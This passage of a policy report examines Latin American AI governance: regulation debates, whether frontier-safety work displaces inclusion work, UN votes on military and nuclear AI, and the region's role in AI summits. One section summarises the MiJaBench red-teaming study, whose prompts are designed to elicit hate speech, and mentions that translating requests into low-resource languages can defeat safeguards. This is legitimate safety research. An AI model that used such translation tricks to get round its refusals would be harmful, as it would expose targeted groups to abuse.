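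Not everyone in Argentina shares the president's position, and many legislators evidently want some regulation of AI. *Regulacion IA* (2025) surveys 193 legislative initiatives in 13 Latin American countries between January 2021 and September 2025, and finds that Mexico and Argentina account for most of them.

Paraguay joined the United States in voting against the appointment of the UN Scientific Panel. This suggests alignment with Washington more than concern for investors, because the panel cannot impose costs on them. Distrust of UN bodies in general could explain the vote equally well. Paraguay has also been working on its own AI legislation, according to Americas Quarterly, so at least some people in its government or legislature do not object to domestic rules on principle.

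El Salvador fits neither description neatly. In 2025 it became one of the first countries in the region to pass an AI law, with "fomento", or promotion, of the technology in its title. Its version of light regulation is thus an early law that is friendly to industry. El Salvador also co-chaired the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva, which a government that only wanted to follow Washington would be unlikely to do. Its conduct suggests both conviction about domestic policy and an interest in international prestige, though chairing can suit a small state whatever it thinks about regulation.

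Public acts can't fully show whether a government opposes AI rules out of conviction or to align with the United States. A finance minister may sincerely believe that rules deter investors and also want those investors to be American companies. Both motives are then part of the same economic plan, and even a candid official might be unable to separate them.

### What could change their minds

Letting Latin American governments help draft international rules would answer much of the sovereignty objection. The BRICS leaders ask for "meaningful participation" by developing countries in UN decisions. If the rules included a compute threshold, that could mean a say in setting the number, a schedule for revising it and an exemption for laboratories that adapt someone else's model. Brazil and Chile have a direct interest in all three because of the next version of Latam-GPT.

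Access to models would matter at least as much. If a rule required tests but let developers publish models that passed, CENIA would still have new models to build on. An agreement could also give regional laboratories secure access to closed models for research. These terms would not satisfy everyone. Florez expects that "whoever owns the models captures the productivity surplus" while other countries rent them, and even a laboratory with excellent access would still be renting. The Global South coalitions would also want public computing and changes to tax and intellectual property rules.

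Supporters of light regulation should judge their case by what investors do after a country regulates. If Brazil's AI bill becomes law, economists could compare investment there with investment in Chile, Colombia and Argentina before and after. They would have to allow for interest rates, electricity prices and public subsidies, and count data centres separately from local software firms, because the law may affect them differently. They would also need to separate the bill's duties on developers from its duties on users of AI, or they would learn little about the effect of model-level rules. If investment fell sharply after a model-level duty took effect, those who favour such rules would have to reconsider. If investment held steady, governments that had opposed the rules out of concern for investment would lose their main argument, but those that had opposed them for Washington's sake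 would have no reason to change their position.

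## Whether safety work competes with inclusion

Some supporters of a development-first approach claim not only that inclusion deserves priority, but also that work on catastrophic risk takes attention, money or legitimacy away from people whom AI already harms. If that is true, a Latin American government that engaged with frontier risk would set inclusion back, however real the risk. Otherwise, governments have less reason to choose between safety work and inclusion.

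### The displacement claim

The best-known proponents are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and the philosopher Émile Torres. Gebru (2022) wrote in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* that the ideology of effective altruism was driving the AI research agenda. In March 2023, more than 2,000 people signed an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. DAIR (2023) replied that the letter's hypothetical risks came from longtermism, an ideology that "ignores the actual harms resulting from the deployment of AI systems today". DAIR's examples included the exploitation of workers, data theft and the concentration of power.

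Torres made the argument about resources after scientists and executives signed a statement on the risk of extinction in May 2023. HOLO's *Émile P. Torres Critiques Elitist AI Safety Open Letter* (2023) quotes Torres, with light edits, as saying that if resources go into preventing "hypothetical AGI dystopias", then "marginalized groups ALSO lose, because they'll continue to be ignored". Torres also complains that lesser harms to marginalised people never attract such signatures, which is a point about legitimacy. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their joint paper, Gebru and Torres argue that the movement to build AGI uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

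Other critics are more moderate. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accepts that existential risks should not be "downplayed entirely", but questions whether they should come first and considers whose livelihoods are at stake in the Global South. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say that their organisation, AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously, but they object to extreme positions that hinder effective governance.

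All these critics need to compare what happened with what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a ministry spends an extra 10 million reais on frontier risk. If it spends 10 million less on inclusion than it would have, displacement is complete, and the ratio of inclusion's loss to safety's gain is 1. If inclusion loses 3 million, the ratio is 0.3. The ratio could be negative if interest in safety brought in money that also paid for bias tests.

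*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the causal steps in one version of the claim, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these distract people from present harms. ChatGPT may have caused the investment, and the investment may have caused the worry. Even if talk of extinction did attract investors, regulators would not necessarily neglect bias as a result. This is a good reply to the argument about hype, but it is less effective against Torres's argument about resources, which assumes only a fixed budget and two groups that want it.

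### What researchers have measured

The best evidence on public attention is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), which reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five news items about existential threats from AI, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes were.

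Reading news items about existential threats raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause them by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Their rating of its capability to cause immediate harm did not fall, and it rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. A smaller rise in the third was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In the second experiment, however, the same news items lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction (p = 0.051). The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop.

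These results count heavily against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about governments, because a participant can rate both kinds of harm highly, while a ministry with one vacant post has to choose which to assign it to. Also, none of the participants was in Latin America. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, also concludes that the experiments do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

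Talking about present harms may even be the best way to win public support for rules on frontier models. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They work for campaign groups, so they have an interest in finding messages that mobilise people.

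The available funding figures are from the United States and don't show safety work displacing inclusion work. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023, three months after the extinction statement. Its grants to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose from $570,000 over five years to $1.33 million over three. Annual funding rose by about two thirds for DAIR and nearly quadrupled for the League. But both might have received even more without the talk of extinction, and foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities.

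The record on policy is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as safety tests. At Bletchley Park a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to catastrophe, and only one with democracy, human rights and fairness. The British organisers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms. The International AI Safety Report also dropped bias in 2026 to concentrate on frontier AI. The summit and the report both gave catastrophic risk space that could have gone to other harms. Whether those harms lost attention overall depends on what other forums did. Latin American ministers, for example, had discussed them in Santiago the week before Bletchley.

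AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. By their keyword count, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and only 609 about both. This separation does not show that safety work displaces ethics work, since one field could grow without shrinking the other. But it makes it harder for a small country to hire one team for both jobs, because few people have experience of both.

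### MiJaBench

*Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026), a Brazilian study, shows what such a team could do. The researchers built MiJaBench at the Federal University of Goiás. This test has 43,961 prompts designed to make a model produce hate speech, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. The prompts target 16 groups, with about 2,000 prompts for each group in each language. The researchers ran them on 14 models: 12 open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, plus Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

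They measured the defence rate, the share of prompts to which a model gives a safe answer. With more than 615,000 answers to judge, they used a majority vote of three other AI models. The vote matched human specialists' labels on 90.5% of a sample of 2,112 answers.

Within a single model, the defence rate varied by up to 42 percentage points depending on the target group. The table gives the averages for groups tested in both languages, in percentage points above or below the mean.

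| Target group | English | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Black people | +12.29 | +4.91 |
| LGBTQIA+ people | +6.50 | +3.10 |
| Muslims | +4.89 | +2.11 |
| Jews | +1.24 | +4.38 |
| Indigenous peoples (US or Brazil) | −2.10 | −1.13 |
| Women | −3.35 | +0.53 |
| Disabled people | −8.05 | −4.07 |

The gap between the best- and worst-protected groups is about 20 points in English and 9 in Portuguese. Brito and colleagues suggest that models learn mainly from public debate in the United States which groups to protect, and that the pattern weakens in another language. The largest Qwen model had a higher defence rate than the smallest, 16% against 2%, but it still protected groups unequally. Its rate was 31% for prompts about Black people and only 7% to 8% for prompts about mental or physical disability.

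An inclusion researcher would call this discrimination, while a safety researcher would conclude that the model had memorised particular cases without learning what makes a request harmful, and would worry about how it handles requests it wasn't trained to refuse. In an experiment relevant to both concerns, researchers gave a small Llama model extra training on examples of good refusals, leaving out every example about Native Americans. Its defence rate for that group still rose from 32% to 73%.

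The test covers only hate speech, so it doesn't show whether the same training would make refusals of weapons requests more general. An AI model wrote the prompts, which may not resemble real abuse. The test included no harmless prompts, so it could not detect whether the extra training also made the model refuse reasonable questions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may score differently.

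### Safeguards in the region's languages

MiJaBench doesn't show whether safeguards are weaker overall in Portuguese than in English. Its prompts in the two languages come from different collections of hate speech, which makes a strict comparison unreliable. But Brito and colleagues cite earlier research in which models resisted harmful requests better in English than in languages with little training data, and translating a request often defeated the safeguard.

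Translating an English safety test is a poor way to check a model in Portuguese, because the model could pass and still fail on insults that Brazilians use. *ToxSyn-PT* (2025), the source of the Portuguese examples in MiJaBench, reports that machine translation of an English collection produced unnatural phrasing and insults that made no sense in Brazil. The stereotype linking Black people with watermelons, for instance, is offensive in the United States but means little in Portuguese.

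There is less evidence for other languages. Spanish has SESGO, a test of stereotypes with Latin American content, but apparently no test of refusals on the scale of MiJaBench. No comparable test seems to exist for any Indigenous language of the region, although researchers have built translation resources for Quechua, Guaraní, Nahuatl and Aymara that could help in writing one. The weakness that the International AI Safety Report describes in less common languages probably affects Guaraní speakers, but its size is unknown.

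### A laboratory tests a model for a health ministry

Suppose Paraguay's health ministry wants to offer the symptom chatbot from Asunción in every public hospital. It first asks a public laboratory to test whether the underlying model gives Guaraní speakers and disabled patients advice as good as everyone else's. The laboratory could also test whether the model helps someone make a pathogen or break into a hospital network.

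| Resource | For bias testing | For dangerous-capability testing | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers and statisticians | Run the tests and check the scoring | The same | Yes |
| Spanish and Guaraní speakers | Write and check patients' questions | Check that refusals hold in both languages | Yes |
| Subject specialists | Clinicians and members of affected communities | Biosecurity and cybersecurity specialists | Rarely |
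| Test data | Realistic cases for each group of patients | Restricted questions about weapons and attacks | No |
| Computing | Many short answers | Short answers, plus long tasks for AI agents | Partly |
| Access to the model | Usually the commercial version | Often a version without safeguards, on secure machines | Partly |

Testing a model on short answers takes little computing. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. If every MiJaBench prompt had 1,500 tokens and every answer 2,048, both near the maximum, one model would process about 156 million tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, that takes 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.56 × 10^8), or about 2.2 × 10^19 operations. CENIA used more than 5,000 times as many to train Latam-GPT. Judging the answers with other models would add to the total, but the total would still be a tiny fraction of a training run.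 Long tests of AI agents take far more computing, so a laboratory might have to choose between those tests and inclusion work.

The laboratory could also save money by not repeating other institutes' work. If a British institute finds that a model can help to make a pathogen, the finding is equally true in Paraguay, but that institute is unlikely to test medical advice in Guaraní. A small laboratory should therefore run the tests that depend on local languages and patients, including tests of whether the model refuses dangerous requests in Guaraní, and rely on other institutes for the rest, provided they share their results.

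Safety and inclusion work overlap even more in incident reporting and audits. One register could record both a chatbot that told a seriously ill Guaraní speaker to go home and an AI agent that entered a hospital's network, though the second report would also need to reach security staff immediately. Auditors investigating either problem need to know how the developer built and tested the model. DAIR itself wants developers to document and disclose their training data and model architectures, and those documents would also help people who test for dangerous capabilities.

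### Safety as a condition for innovation

*AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a Brookings commentary by Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), argues that safety spending supports development. They cite the 2022 ransomware attack on Costa Rica, which they say cost about 2.4% of annual GDP. They also argue that people adopted M-PESA, Kenya's mobile payment service, because its security and institutional backing earned their trust. Their example of neglected safety is the Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, which cost more than $2 billion and never operated.

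Costa Rica is Wiaterek and colleagues' most convincing case, but it supports spending on ordinary network security more than on frontier testing, since the attack didn't need an AI model. The M-PESA example lacks a comparison with a similar service that had weaker security. Bataan could support the opposite conclusion, because worries about safety helped to keep a finished plant closed. Wiaterek and colleagues also put Africa's losses from cybercrime in 2021 at 10% of GDP, or $4.12 billion, but the continent's GDP is in the trillions, so the two figures can't both be right. Their general argument is still plausible for a health ministry, because patients who don't trust a chatbot won't use it, but it works best for security and reliability, which advocates of inclusion already want.

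### Where the competition is real

Safety work competes with inclusion most clearly for diplomats' time. If a small G77 delegation spends an hour on testing frontier models, it has one less hour for negotiations on finance or digital access. Shared tools don't help much with this, although a single session on testing could cover both bias and dangerous capabilities.

Whether research grants for safety take money from inclusion depends on who pays. The foreign philanthropists behind most of the region's safety research would probably not have paid for rural internet access instead. The principal funder has given perhaps $800,000 in total to build up the field in the region. At five reais to the dollar, that is 4 million reais, less than 0.2% of the 2.3 billion reais in the AI package that Lula announced in August 2026. But if a national science council such as CONICET or CNPq created a safety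 programme within a fixed budget, some other research would lose funding, though not necessarily research on inclusion. The loss can be hard to trace. At least part of the funding for MiJaBench, for example, came from a project to develop "digital human" technology at a centre for immersive technologies.

Computing is a similar case. Long tests of AI agents could delay the training of a regional model if both needed the same public machines, but a bias test like MiJaBench would barely delay it.

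Four kinds of record would settle much of what remains:

- ministries' planned and actual spending on AI, with separate lines for access, skills, bias and frontier risk
- the hours that diplomats and regulators spend on each subject
- grant applications and awards by topic, including the applications that councils rejected
- the waiting times and allocation of public computing

Brazil could provide a first test once its new centre for trustworthy AI starts to receive its 25 million reais a year. If federal spending on connectivity and Indigenous-language technology then fell 5 million reais below its previous path, and spending on comparable programmes unrelated to AI did not fall, the displacement ratio would be about 0.2. If spending on those programmes fell just as much, a general budget cut would be the more likely cause. Economists would also need to know how the centre's staff divided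 their time, because if they spent most of it on bias tests, the centre's funding would largely count as inclusion spending.

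## The region's record on military AI

None of the region's joint texts on AI names catastrophic risk, but many Latin American governments have warned explicitly of an AI catastrophe in disarmament forums. They have also asked for a treaty there that would set binding limits on autonomous weapons, against the wishes of several major military powers.

### Tlatelolco and Belén

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which Latin American governments opened for signature in 1967, bans nuclear weapons from the region. All 33 states of Latin America and the Caribbean have since joined it.

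In February 2023, Costa Rica hosted a regional conference in the town of Belén on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated them. More than 30 governments, nearly the whole region, joined the resulting Belén Communiqué. They called for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument containing both prohibitions and regulations, and they considered meaningful human control essential. In the usual version of this approach, states would ban weapons that nobody can adequately control and restrict the rest, for instance by limiting where and for how long they operate. (The organisations behind the Globethics paper want a ban on lethal autonomous weapons altogether.)

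Eight months later in Santiago, ministers discussing the ethics of AI agreed only to begin analysing whether the region needed new laws.

### Mexico's resolution on nuclear command

A nuclear command, control and communications system includes the sensors that detect an attack, the people and computers that interpret the data, and the links that carry a launch order. Suppose an AI system in this system mistakes radar noise for incoming missiles and reports an attack with high confidence. The president has only minutes to respond. Advisers under that pressure tend to trust the AI, so a technical error could start a nuclear war even though a person gives the order.

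On 8 October 2025, Mexico's acting head of mission, Alicia Buenrostro Massieu, told the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, that AI could one day make decisions about using nuclear weapons, with "catastrophic consequences" (*Intervención de la Emb. Alicia Buenrostro Massieu*, 2025). She also asked for a binding treaty on autonomous weapons "without delay or preconditions". She linked disarmament to development by asking what the around $100 billion the world spent on nuclear weapons in 2023 could have done for humanitarian work or the UN's development goals.

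Mexico submitted a draft resolution with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Ten more states co-sponsored it, including Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic and Honduras, according to the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025). Nine of the 16 sponsors were Latin American.

The final text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), also known as resolution 80/23. In the preamble, member states worry that AI could reduce human control and shorten the time available for a response. They also list technical weaknesses, such as malfunction, intrusion, biased training data and "hallucinations" (false output that looks plausible), which could have "serious and catastrophic outcomes". The four operative paragraphs are, in short:

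1. The Assembly demands that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons.
2. It urges nuclear-weapon states to adopt and publish policies confirming this, and confirming that such systems will not decide on their own to use nuclear weapons. These states should also report voluntarily on how they carry the policies out.
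3. It stresses the urgent need for common understandings and confidence-building measures, which states would develop in disarmament bodies and other forums.
4. It puts the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, in autumn 2026.

The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

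### How the region voted

The Assembly adopted two other resolutions on military AI that day. In one, it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon, to finish drafting elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "with a view to future negotiations". The committee had approved that resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The Netherlands and South Korea proposed the other, which covers military AI in general and set up informal talks in Geneva in 2026. The full Assembly adopted it by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions.

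The table uses the committee's roll calls for the nuclear and general texts, and the plenary vote for the autonomous weapons text. For that plenary vote, the United Nations names only the states that opposed the text or abstained. Any other state either voted in favour or was among the 16 of the UN's 193 members that did not vote.

| State | Nuclear command (committee) | AI in the military domain (committee) | Autonomous weapons (plenary) |
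|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Guatemala, Haiti, Honduras, Mexico, Panama, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay | For | For | For or no vote |
| Antigua and Barbuda, Bahamas, Barbados, Belize, Guyana, Jamaica, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | For | For | For or no vote |
| Bolivia | For | No vote | For or no vote |
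| Argentina | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Nicaragua | No vote | Abstained | Abstained |
| Dominica, Grenada, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Venezuela | No vote | No vote | For or no vote |
| **All UN members (for, against, abstaining)** | 115, 8, 44 | 163, 5, 5 | 164, 6, 7 |

In the committee, 27 of the region's 33 states voted for Mexico's text and only Argentina voted against it. The lack of a recorded vote is weak evidence of a state's opinion. Venezuela, for example, has no recorded vote even on disarmament drafts that it sponsored, so its absence here probably had nothing to do with AI.

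The committee also voted separately on the sixth paragraph of the preamble, which in the adopted text warns of "catastrophic outcomes". It passed by 94 votes to 8, with 47 abstentions. The Cartagena declaration of August 2024 does not mention risk in its main part. Of the 17 countries behind it, 16 are members of the UN, and less than 15 months later all of them except Argentina voted for the paragraph on catastrophe. These 15 countries' silence on risk at Cartagena therefore can't have come from a general refusal to use such language about AI.

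El Salvador and Paraguay, which favour light regulation of AI at home, voted for Mexico's text although the United States opposed it. Paraguay therefore doesn't follow Washington on every AI question, despite its vote against the UN Scientific Panel.

### Argentina's dissent

Argentina opposed Mexico's resolution in both the committee and the plenary. It also voted against the paragraph on catastrophic outcomes and against putting the subject on the next session's agenda. It voted for operative paragraph 8 of the text on AI in the military domain, voted against paragraphs 9 and 10, and abstained on the text as a whole. It also abstained in the plenary vote on autonomous weapons.

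Argentina's reasons are unclear. In *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, a report on the session for a feminist peace organisation, Bjertén and Varella (2025) quote an Argentine explanation of vote only on small arms, where the delegation objected to a "sector specific approach to human rights". They also quote the American explanation on military AI, which warned against "a global governance regime" and claimed that settling AI's future at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. President Milei's government says similar things about regulation, but his diplomats may have had other reasons for their vote.

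The roll calls show that Argentina was not simply copying the United States. The United States voted against all three AI texts, while Argentina opposed only one. Argentina also supported two other resolutions that the United States opposed. The United States cast the only vote against the first, on the treaty banning nuclear tests, and only Israel joined it in opposing the second, on preventing an arms race in space.

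Argentina's position on nuclear disarmament more likely explains its vote on nuclear command. Argentina was the only Latin American state to vote against Myanmar's broad disarmament resolution in the same session, and it joined Israel and the United States in rejecting a text on a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. If that is the reason, its vote on Mexico's text is weaker evidence of its view of AI than the abstentions are.

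The abstention on autonomous weapons is a clearer change of policy. In 2023, before Milei took office, Argentina joined other governments in proposing a binding protocol on these weapons in Geneva. The reversal is an example of the political turnover that Levy Daniel warned about, and it shows that even an established position on disarmament can depend on who is president.

Nicaragua's abstentions have a different political context. It abstained on both the general text and the one on autonomous weapons, as did Iran and Saudi Arabia, whose governments are not known for distrusting state control of technology.

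### The votes and talks of late 2026

When the First Committee returned to military AI in October 2026, the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement, which includes many Latin American states, insisted on human control. The United States argued that the UN was the wrong place to discuss military "superintelligence", according to PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire*.

Support for action on autonomous weapons remained broad. *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, an undated announcement by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, probably refers to the committee vote of autumn 2026, since its total matches neither of the 2025 votes. If so, seven more states supported the resolution than in the committee vote a year earlier.

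Broad support did not produce a treaty. In November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held a review conference in Geneva, where UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Nearly 100 countries wanted such a treaty quickly, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments, and any party can block a proposal because the convention works by consensus. On 21 November, delegates agreed to work towards an accord by 2028 but left open whether it would be binding (The News International, 2026, *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'*).

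Nearly four years after Belén, the region's governments still had no promise of the treaty they had asked for. They could try to negotiate one outside the convention, as states did with the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not veto such a treaty, but it would bind them only if they joined.

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons took that route, and most Latin American states belong to it. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reported that in December 2026 the treaty's 75 parties asked states with nuclear weapons to keep them under human control because of the risks of AI. The nuclear powers did not attend the meeting.

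### Weaknesses of the nuclear resolution

Mexico's resolution does not ban AI from nuclear command systems. Member states even want to explore how AI could help verify disarmament. A government could let AI interpret its radar data, rank possible threats and recommend a response, and still claim to comply because a person makes the final decision. The president in the radar example makes that decision, but has no time to check whether the warning is true. The resolution does not define "human control and oversight", so it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require a second source of information.

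Its obligations are also political. The Assembly can "demand" human control but cannot enforce the demand, and it makes reporting voluntary and subject to national security. The second paragraph is addressed to "nuclear-weapon States", which under the Non-Proliferation Treaty are only China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that the request for published policies does not apply to them.

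None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons voted for the resolution. In the committee, six opposed it and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Bjertén and Varella call the resolution "an important step" but see "grave danger" in the failure of nuclear-armed states and some of their allies to support it.

Yet at least five of the nine have accepted a version of the principle. The preamble cites a joint affirmation by China and the United States in November 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and similar commitments by France and the United Kingdom. In October 2026 an Indian delegate told the First Committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). Mexico and its partners also wanted human control over the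 whole command system, not just the decision to launch, and they wanted the UN to keep discussing the issue. The nuclear powers may have objected to either of these additions while agreeing about the launch decision.

### Whether the position carries over to civilian models

The disarmament record gives good reasons to think Latin American governments might support rules on frontier models. They fear a loss of human control, and the technical weaknesses they list in resolution 80/23 also occur in civilian models. At Belén they asked for binding law instead of voluntary principles. They were willing to act before any AI system had launched a nuclear weapon, unlike advocates who would start with documented harm. They also made demands about a technology that none of them has, and none of them has frontier models either.

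But the disarmament texts are closer to deployment-level rules than to model-level ones. Requiring human control over nuclear command, for example, limits how governments use AI. A company could train a model that helps people make pathogens without breaching either resolution 80/23 or a treaty on autonomous weapons. A government can therefore support a ban on one military use of AI without supporting tests of every powerful model before release.

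Different officials often handle military and civilian AI, too. Foreign ministries send disarmament specialists to the First Committee, while the regional AI summits mostly bring together officials responsible for science, technology or digital policy. The UN also separates the subjects by limiting the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. The separation is probably weakest in small countries, where a few diplomats cover many subjects. El Salvador sponsored Mexico's resolution and co-chaired the Global Dialogue, and PressAfrik reports that a Salvadoran, Egriselda López, chairs the UN's new mechanism on security in cyberspace. Such a government would need little new expertise to connect the military and civilian debates.

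Legal tradition is harder to transfer to frontier AI. A Mexican diplomat who speaks about nuclear risk can draw on the Treaty of Tlatelolco, the laws of war and decades of work with allies such as Austria and Ireland. Negotiators on frontier models have few such precedents and would first have to agree on which models to cover and who should test them.

Civilian AI is also more divisive at the UN. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that on 25 November 2026 another General Assembly committee approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the European Union had objected to it. A Latin American government proposing rules on AI models could not count on the large majorities it was used to in disarmament votes.

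Latin American states also have more to lose from rules on civilian AI. They give up nothing when they ask nuclear powers to keep people in charge of nuclear missiles. But they buy civilian AI, and some hope to build it, so a rule that raised prices or restricted open models could affect their own hospitals and laboratories. Their votes on military AI do not show whether they would accept such a rule.

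The demand for human control would be the easiest part to extend to civilian AI, because Latin American governments would give up little by doing so. A delegate to the Global Dialogue could propose the words "human control and oversight" from resolution 80/23 for highly autonomous civilian systems. The nine Latin American sponsors would find it awkward to reject wording they had put forward, though they would still have to decide what it requires of a developer.

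## The region's place in AI safety diplomacy

Every Latin American state can vote on disarmament at the UN, but the British government chose whom to invite to the first AI safety summit. The region has since gained a larger role in AI diplomacy, mostly at the UN, where its diplomats have led negotiations and chaired meetings. Its role has grown much less in the bodies that test advanced models.

### Endorsements at four summits

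The AI summits in Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced a text for governments to endorse. The endorsements in the table come from the UK government's list for Bletchley, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), the Canadian government's copy of the AI Action Summit statement (2025), and the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026). The last column shows how many times the word "frontier" appears in each text.

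| Summit | Subject of the text | States from the region | Share of all endorsing states | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Serious and even catastrophic risks from frontier models | Brazil, Chile | 2 of 28 | 8 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Severe risks from frontier models, alongside innovation and inclusivity | Chile, Mexico | 2 of 27 | 13 |
| Paris, February 2025 | Access to AI, openness, work and sustainability | Brazil, Chile, Mexico, Uruguay | 4 of 58 | 0 |
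| New Delhi, February 2026 | Sharing AI's benefits for development and growth | Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Guatemala, Guyana, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Suriname, Trinidad and Tobago | 13 of 90 | 0 |

Inclusion was on the summits' agenda from the start. At Bletchley Park, governments welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity, and in Seoul ministers gave inclusivity its own section in their statement. The Paris text no longer mentioned frontier models. Participants there put access to AI first among six priorities and commended the earlier summits for their work on safety. They promised to keep addressing only risks to "information integrity".

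The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and does not use "risk" or "safety", though it calls for secure and trustworthy AI. Its main outcome in that area is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks.

Regional endorsements rose from two to thirteen as the summits' focus moved from safety to inclusion, but the summits also grew. The region's share of endorsing states was about 7% at each of the first three summits and 14% in New Delhi, compared with its 17% share of UN members. Few Latin American governments had the chance to endorse the texts on safety, so the increase doesn't show that they prefer summits on inclusion. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* membership notice, last updated in July 2025, indicates that Brazil, Chile and Mexico were the only states from the region among the 30 that Britain invited to Bletchley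 Park.

Brazil, Chile and Mexico each endorsed at least one of the two texts on frontier risk. Chile endorsed both and is the only state in the region on all four lists. Brazil is missing only from the Seoul statement, and Mexico only from the Bletchley one. Either country could have been absent because it objected to the text or because its minister did not travel.

Agreement with the theme doesn't fully explain which states are on the New Delhi list either. Twenty of the region's 33 states are missing, including Argentina, El Salvador, and both Uruguay and the Dominican Republic, which hosted the regional ministerial summits of 2024 and 2026. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Costa Rica and Guatemala joined only after the summit, so some governments may just be slow to join.

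*AI Action Summit*, an article by the Paraguayan digital-rights organisation TEDIC, gives a longer list of signatories for Paris, with Colombia and Peru signing on the first day and Argentina, Barbados, Guatemala, Haiti, Jamaica and Panama on the second. None of these eight countries is on the list that Canada published. A government could have signed later, but the claim about the second day looks like a mistake.

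TEDIC is more reliable on the mood of the meeting, which its director attended. It found the African Union prominent and Latin America "largely absent", with Chile, Brazil and Costa Rica present but having little influence on the agenda. The Paris text supports this judgement. In it, participants acknowledge the African Union's AI strategy alongside the work of the OECD, the Council of Europe, the European Union, the G7 and the G20, but mention no Latin American declaration, although the region had adopted four by then. The African Union Commission also signed in its own name, unlike CELAC.

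### Experts and testing bodies

Governments nominate the members of the advisory panel for the International AI Safety Report. Members advise the report's chair and are supposed to promote the findings at home. In July 2025 Brazil's nominee was André Carlos Ponce de Leon Ferreira de Carvalho, a computer scientist at the University of São Paulo. Chile's was Raquel Pezoa of the Federico Santa María Technical University, and Mexico's was José Ramón López Portillo, managing director of LobsterTel.

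Two of the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition also work in the region: Teresa Ludermir at the Federal University of Pernambuco and Alvaro Soto at the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile. But none of the writers lists a Latin American affiliation. Bengio and colleagues say that the government nominees provided only technical feedback and that the writing team had full discretion over the content. A nominee could therefore point out, for example, that the evidence on Portuguese was thin, but could not require the writers to add a paragraph about it.

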